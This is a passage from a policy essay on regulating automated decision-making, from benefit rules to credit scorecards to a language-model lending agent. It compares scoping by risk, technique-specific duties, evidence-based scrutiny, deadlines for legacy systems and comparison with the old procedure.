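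Neutral wording can also hide a choice that suits one technique. The legal scholar Paul Ohm argued in 2010 that surveillance laws should name the technologies they cover, so that legislators have to debate whether the police should have the same powers over each new technology. A neutral law extends those powers automatically. Brad Greenberg argued in 2016 that lawmakers who write neutral copyright laws still have the technologies of their own time in mind, and that courts must later guess how the words apply to technologies nobody foresaw.

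The American health rule's duty to identify risky tools applies to those with an input that measures race, sex or another protected trait. That works well for the old kidney equation, but a learned model can treat groups differently without any such input. The lending model that Coots and colleagues audited used neither race nor gender, yet it overestimated the risk of lending to women. A hospital using a similar model would still be subject to the general ban on discrimination, but it might have no duty to check whether the model treats groups differently.

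Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring organisations to compare results across groups, and by testing draft wording on several techniques before adopting it. Regular reviews would also provide some of the debate that Ohm wants. Canada reviews its directive every two years, and *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the team in charge calls the impact assessment a work in progress. The drawback of Ohm's alternative is that a law that names today's techniques leaves people unprotected against new ones until legislators act. That may be acceptable when the law gives power to the police, but it is harder to accept when the law protects borrowers.

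Some hazards exist in only a few systems. A scorecard can't break into another company's computers, so a uniform rule would either require its owner to answer pointless questions about that risk or omit questions that matter for an agent. A law could deal with this without naming a technique by requiring access limits for any system that can send messages, move money or run commands on other computers. It might mostly cover agents, but it would also cover an old payment program with unlimited access to a bank account, and that program probably needs limits too.

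### Five designs and four systems

Most of these answers keep a neutral trigger but let the duties vary, and lawmakers can combine the two in several ways. Four invented systems show the differences:

- The benefit rule is a program from 2012 that suspends payments if a claimant's bank balance is more than 10% above what they declared. Officials chose the 10%, and no statute mentions it.
- The manual scorecard is a logistic regression with hand-drawn bins. A lender has used it since 2016 and never followed up the people it refused.
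- The machine-learned scorecard is the same lender's proposed replacement, in which software chooses the bins and the variables.
- The agent is a language-model system that another lender wants to use in place of loan officers. It would read documents, write to applicants and pay out approved loans.

| Design | Benefit rule | Manual scorecard | Machine-learned scorecard | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
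| Scope set by use and technique together | Nothing | Full duties | Full duties | Unclear |
| Neutral trigger, extra duties by technique | Public listing, error check, appeals | The same, plus tests on fresh cases | The same as the manual card, plus a record of what the software chose | Public listing, error check, appeals, limits on access, logs of its actions |
| Scrutiny that eases with evidence | Close checks until officials measure its errors | Close checks until the lender measures its errors | Close checks at launch, then lighter ones | Close checks that restart after major updates |
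| Deadline for old systems | Review by a fixed date | Review by a fixed date, unless the lender replaces it first | Review before launch | Review before launch |
| Comparison with the old procedure | Nothing | Nothing, but it is the baseline for its replacement | Must do at least as well as the manual card | Must do at least as well as the loan officers |

### Scope by risk instead of by "AI"

Schuett argued in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that lawmakers shouldn't use the term AI to decide what a law covers. A good legal definition covers neither too much nor too little, and is precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Schuett found existing definitions of AI vague and far too broad, and some also too narrow. For example, a definition that requires a system to achieve its goals would exclude a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians.

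Schuett suggests starting instead with the risk and describing its source by how people make a system, what they use it for and what it can do. A law could combine these elements by applying, for example, to "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". Schuett thought the European Commission's 2021 proposal already worked roughly this way, since its lists of techniques and uses determined which systems it covered and the term AI was an "empty shell".

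Combining elements makes a rule more precise but narrows its scope. Schuett accepted that techniques, uses and capabilities each cover too little on their own, and requiring them in combination can only reduce coverage further. A law on "credit and benefit decisions based on supervised learning" would not cover the benefit rule. It might not cover the agent either, since a lender can instruct a general-purpose language model to assess loans without training it on any labelled loan decisions.

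The technique is the weakest of the three elements. Schuett thought it easy to tell whether a system uses a given technique, and wrote that a recruiting system "based on a simple statistical approach" would be less risky than one based on supervised learning. But under Schuett's proposed definition, supervised learning means learning from labelled examples, and a lender's past loans are labelled as repaid or not. A logistic regression trained on those loans is therefore both a simple statistical approach and supervised learning, and the law would fully cover the manual scorecard.

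Using "or" would work better. A law could cover any system that decides on credit or benefits, or that can make decisions with significant effects on its own. That would include all four systems. It would keep Schuett's main idea of starting from the risk but would no longer need to mention a technique.

### Extra duties for particular techniques

A law with a neutral trigger can give every covered system the same basic duties and add others where a technique creates a particular problem. A 2024 American rule on health software similarly covers two kinds of tools but treats them differently. *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), from the federal office for health information technology (ONC), separates "predictive" tools, which rely on relationships learned from data, from "evidence-based" ones, which apply written rules. For example, a reminder to book a follow-up appointment within 12 weeks,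 as a clinical guideline recommends, is evidence-based.

In the table, all four systems need a public listing, an error check and a route for appeals. The two scorecards also need tests on fresh cases, because a model fitted to past loans may do worse on new ones. The agent also needs logs of what it does and limits on its access. The error check for the benefit rule could be short. Officials could take 200 suspended claims, look at the claimants' actual circumstances and count how many had done nothing wrong.

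This design makes mislabelling less profitable. Suppose, using invented figures, that the full duties cost £20,000 a year. If they apply only to AI, a lender saves the whole £20,000 by arguing that its scorecard isn't AI. If basic duties costing £14,000 apply to every system and only the extra £6,000 of duties is specific to AI, the same argument saves only £6,000. Misclassifying a system by mistake would also do less harm, because the system would still have had a basic check.

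The main drawback is that the basic duties would burden organisations that now have none. A small charity with a written rule for awarding grants might respond by dropping the rule and having its staff judge each case. That would be another way to avoid the law if it covers only software, but if it also covers people's judgement, regulators will have far more to check.

### Scrutiny that eases as evidence builds

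Scrutiny could also depend on how much is known about a procedure's errors. Suppose the law allows an error rate of up to 5% and requires close checks until the upper end of the 95% confidence interval falls below 5%. If auditors check 200 of the machine-learned scorecard's decisions and find six mistakes, the observed rate is 3% but the upper end is 6.4%, so the close checks continue. If they find 15 mistakes in 500 decisions, the observed rate is still 3% but the upper end is 4.9%, so lighter monitoring can begin.

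This design gives new systems more scrutiny only when there is less evidence about them than about the procedures they replace. Long use would count in a system's favor only if someone had recorded the results. The manual scorecard would get no credit for its years of use, because the lender never checked what happened to the applicants it refused. The European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, treat long use itself as a sign that a system isn't AI.

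Agents would be the hardest systems to qualify for lighter monitoring. If the lender replaces the underlying language model every four months, evidence about the old version may be of little use in judging the new one. Repeating the full review each time would be expensive, and the lender might put off updates that make the agent safer. A regulator could instead require the lender to run both versions on the same few hundred past cases, and require another full review only if their decisions differ substantially. This would catch changes in ordinary lending decisions, but the lender would need separate tests for rare and dangerous actions.

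Evidence can also go out of date. A scorecard that passed its audit before a recession may fail afterwards, so the rule needs a way to tighten checks again. The lender shouldn't choose which decisions the auditors see. Auditors need a random sample of refusals, and the lender would have to approve some of those applicants anyway to learn whether the refusals were right. That costs money, so the law would need to cap the losses or accept weaker evidence.

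### Deadlines for old systems

A deadline gives the owners of old systems time to adapt without exempting those systems forever. Canada has used deadlines for systems that its directive already covers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) records that new systems had six months to comply with requirements added in April 2023, and existing ones had a year. The changed requirements included bias testing, peer review and explanations. After another revision in 2025, systems from before 24 June 2025 had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* and *SCITUS* (2026).

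If the benefit rule belonged to a Canadian department, its 2012 date would exempt it from the entire directive, and later deadlines wouldn't change that. California is stricter, requiring businesses that were already using automated technology for significant decisions before 2026, and still use it, to complete a risk assessment by the end of 2027. The EU's August 2030 deadline covers old high-risk systems intended for public authorities, but only if they count as AI, which the benefit rule doesn't.

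A single date could leave regulators with thousands of reviews at once. Lawmakers could set earlier dates for systems that affect more people, so that a national benefit rule is reviewed before a small lender's scorecard. They also need to decide what happens when an old system fails its review. A welfare office can't stop paying benefits while it rebuilds its software, but it could protect claimants by having staff check every suspension until the repair is finished.

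### Comparing the new with the old

The last design requires anyone who replaces a procedure to show that the new one does at least as well. It follows directly from the replacement argument. In the 2024 review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed a mild version, which would ask departments whether clients, journalists, auditors or parliamentary committees had raised problems with the existing service, and whether the new system's effectiveness would outweigh its possible harms. These questions would make a department think about the old procedure but wouldn't require it to measure anything.

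Measuring the difference can take less work than it sounds. Suppose the lender runs 1,000 past applications through both scorecards and they agree on 900. On each of those 900, the cards are both right or both wrong, so auditors need to investigate only the 100 disagreements. If the new card is right in 60 of them and the old one in 40, the new card makes 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000 applications. If the cards were equally good, the new one would be right in 60 or more of the 100 less than 3% of the time.

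The result would not show how often either card is wrong, because both could make the same mistakes in the other 900 cases, where they agree. Auditors should also check a small sample of those cases and look at the disagreements group by group. The lender should include a refitted version of the manual card in the comparison.

The lender can't test the agent on past applications alone, because the agent writes to applicants and asks for documents, which affects what information it receives. The lender would need a randomised trial comparing the agent with its loan officers. Comparisons with loan officers would reveal little about dangerous actions too rare to appear in a trial, so the limits on access would still be necessary.

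A comparison can also set too low a standard. If the loan officers are prejudiced, a slightly less prejudiced agent would pass, so the law also needs a minimum standard. The minimum must apply to the officers too, or a lender whose agent fails it could keep using officers who are more prejudiced.

A required comparison alone would leave the benefit rule unexamined, because nobody has proposed replacing it. It might even protect the rule, since officials who suspect the rule is inaccurate could avoid finding out by never proposing an alternative. A deadline for reviewing old systems would prevent this by requiring officials to measure the rule's errors whether or not they wanted to replace it. The results would then serve as the baseline for any new system.
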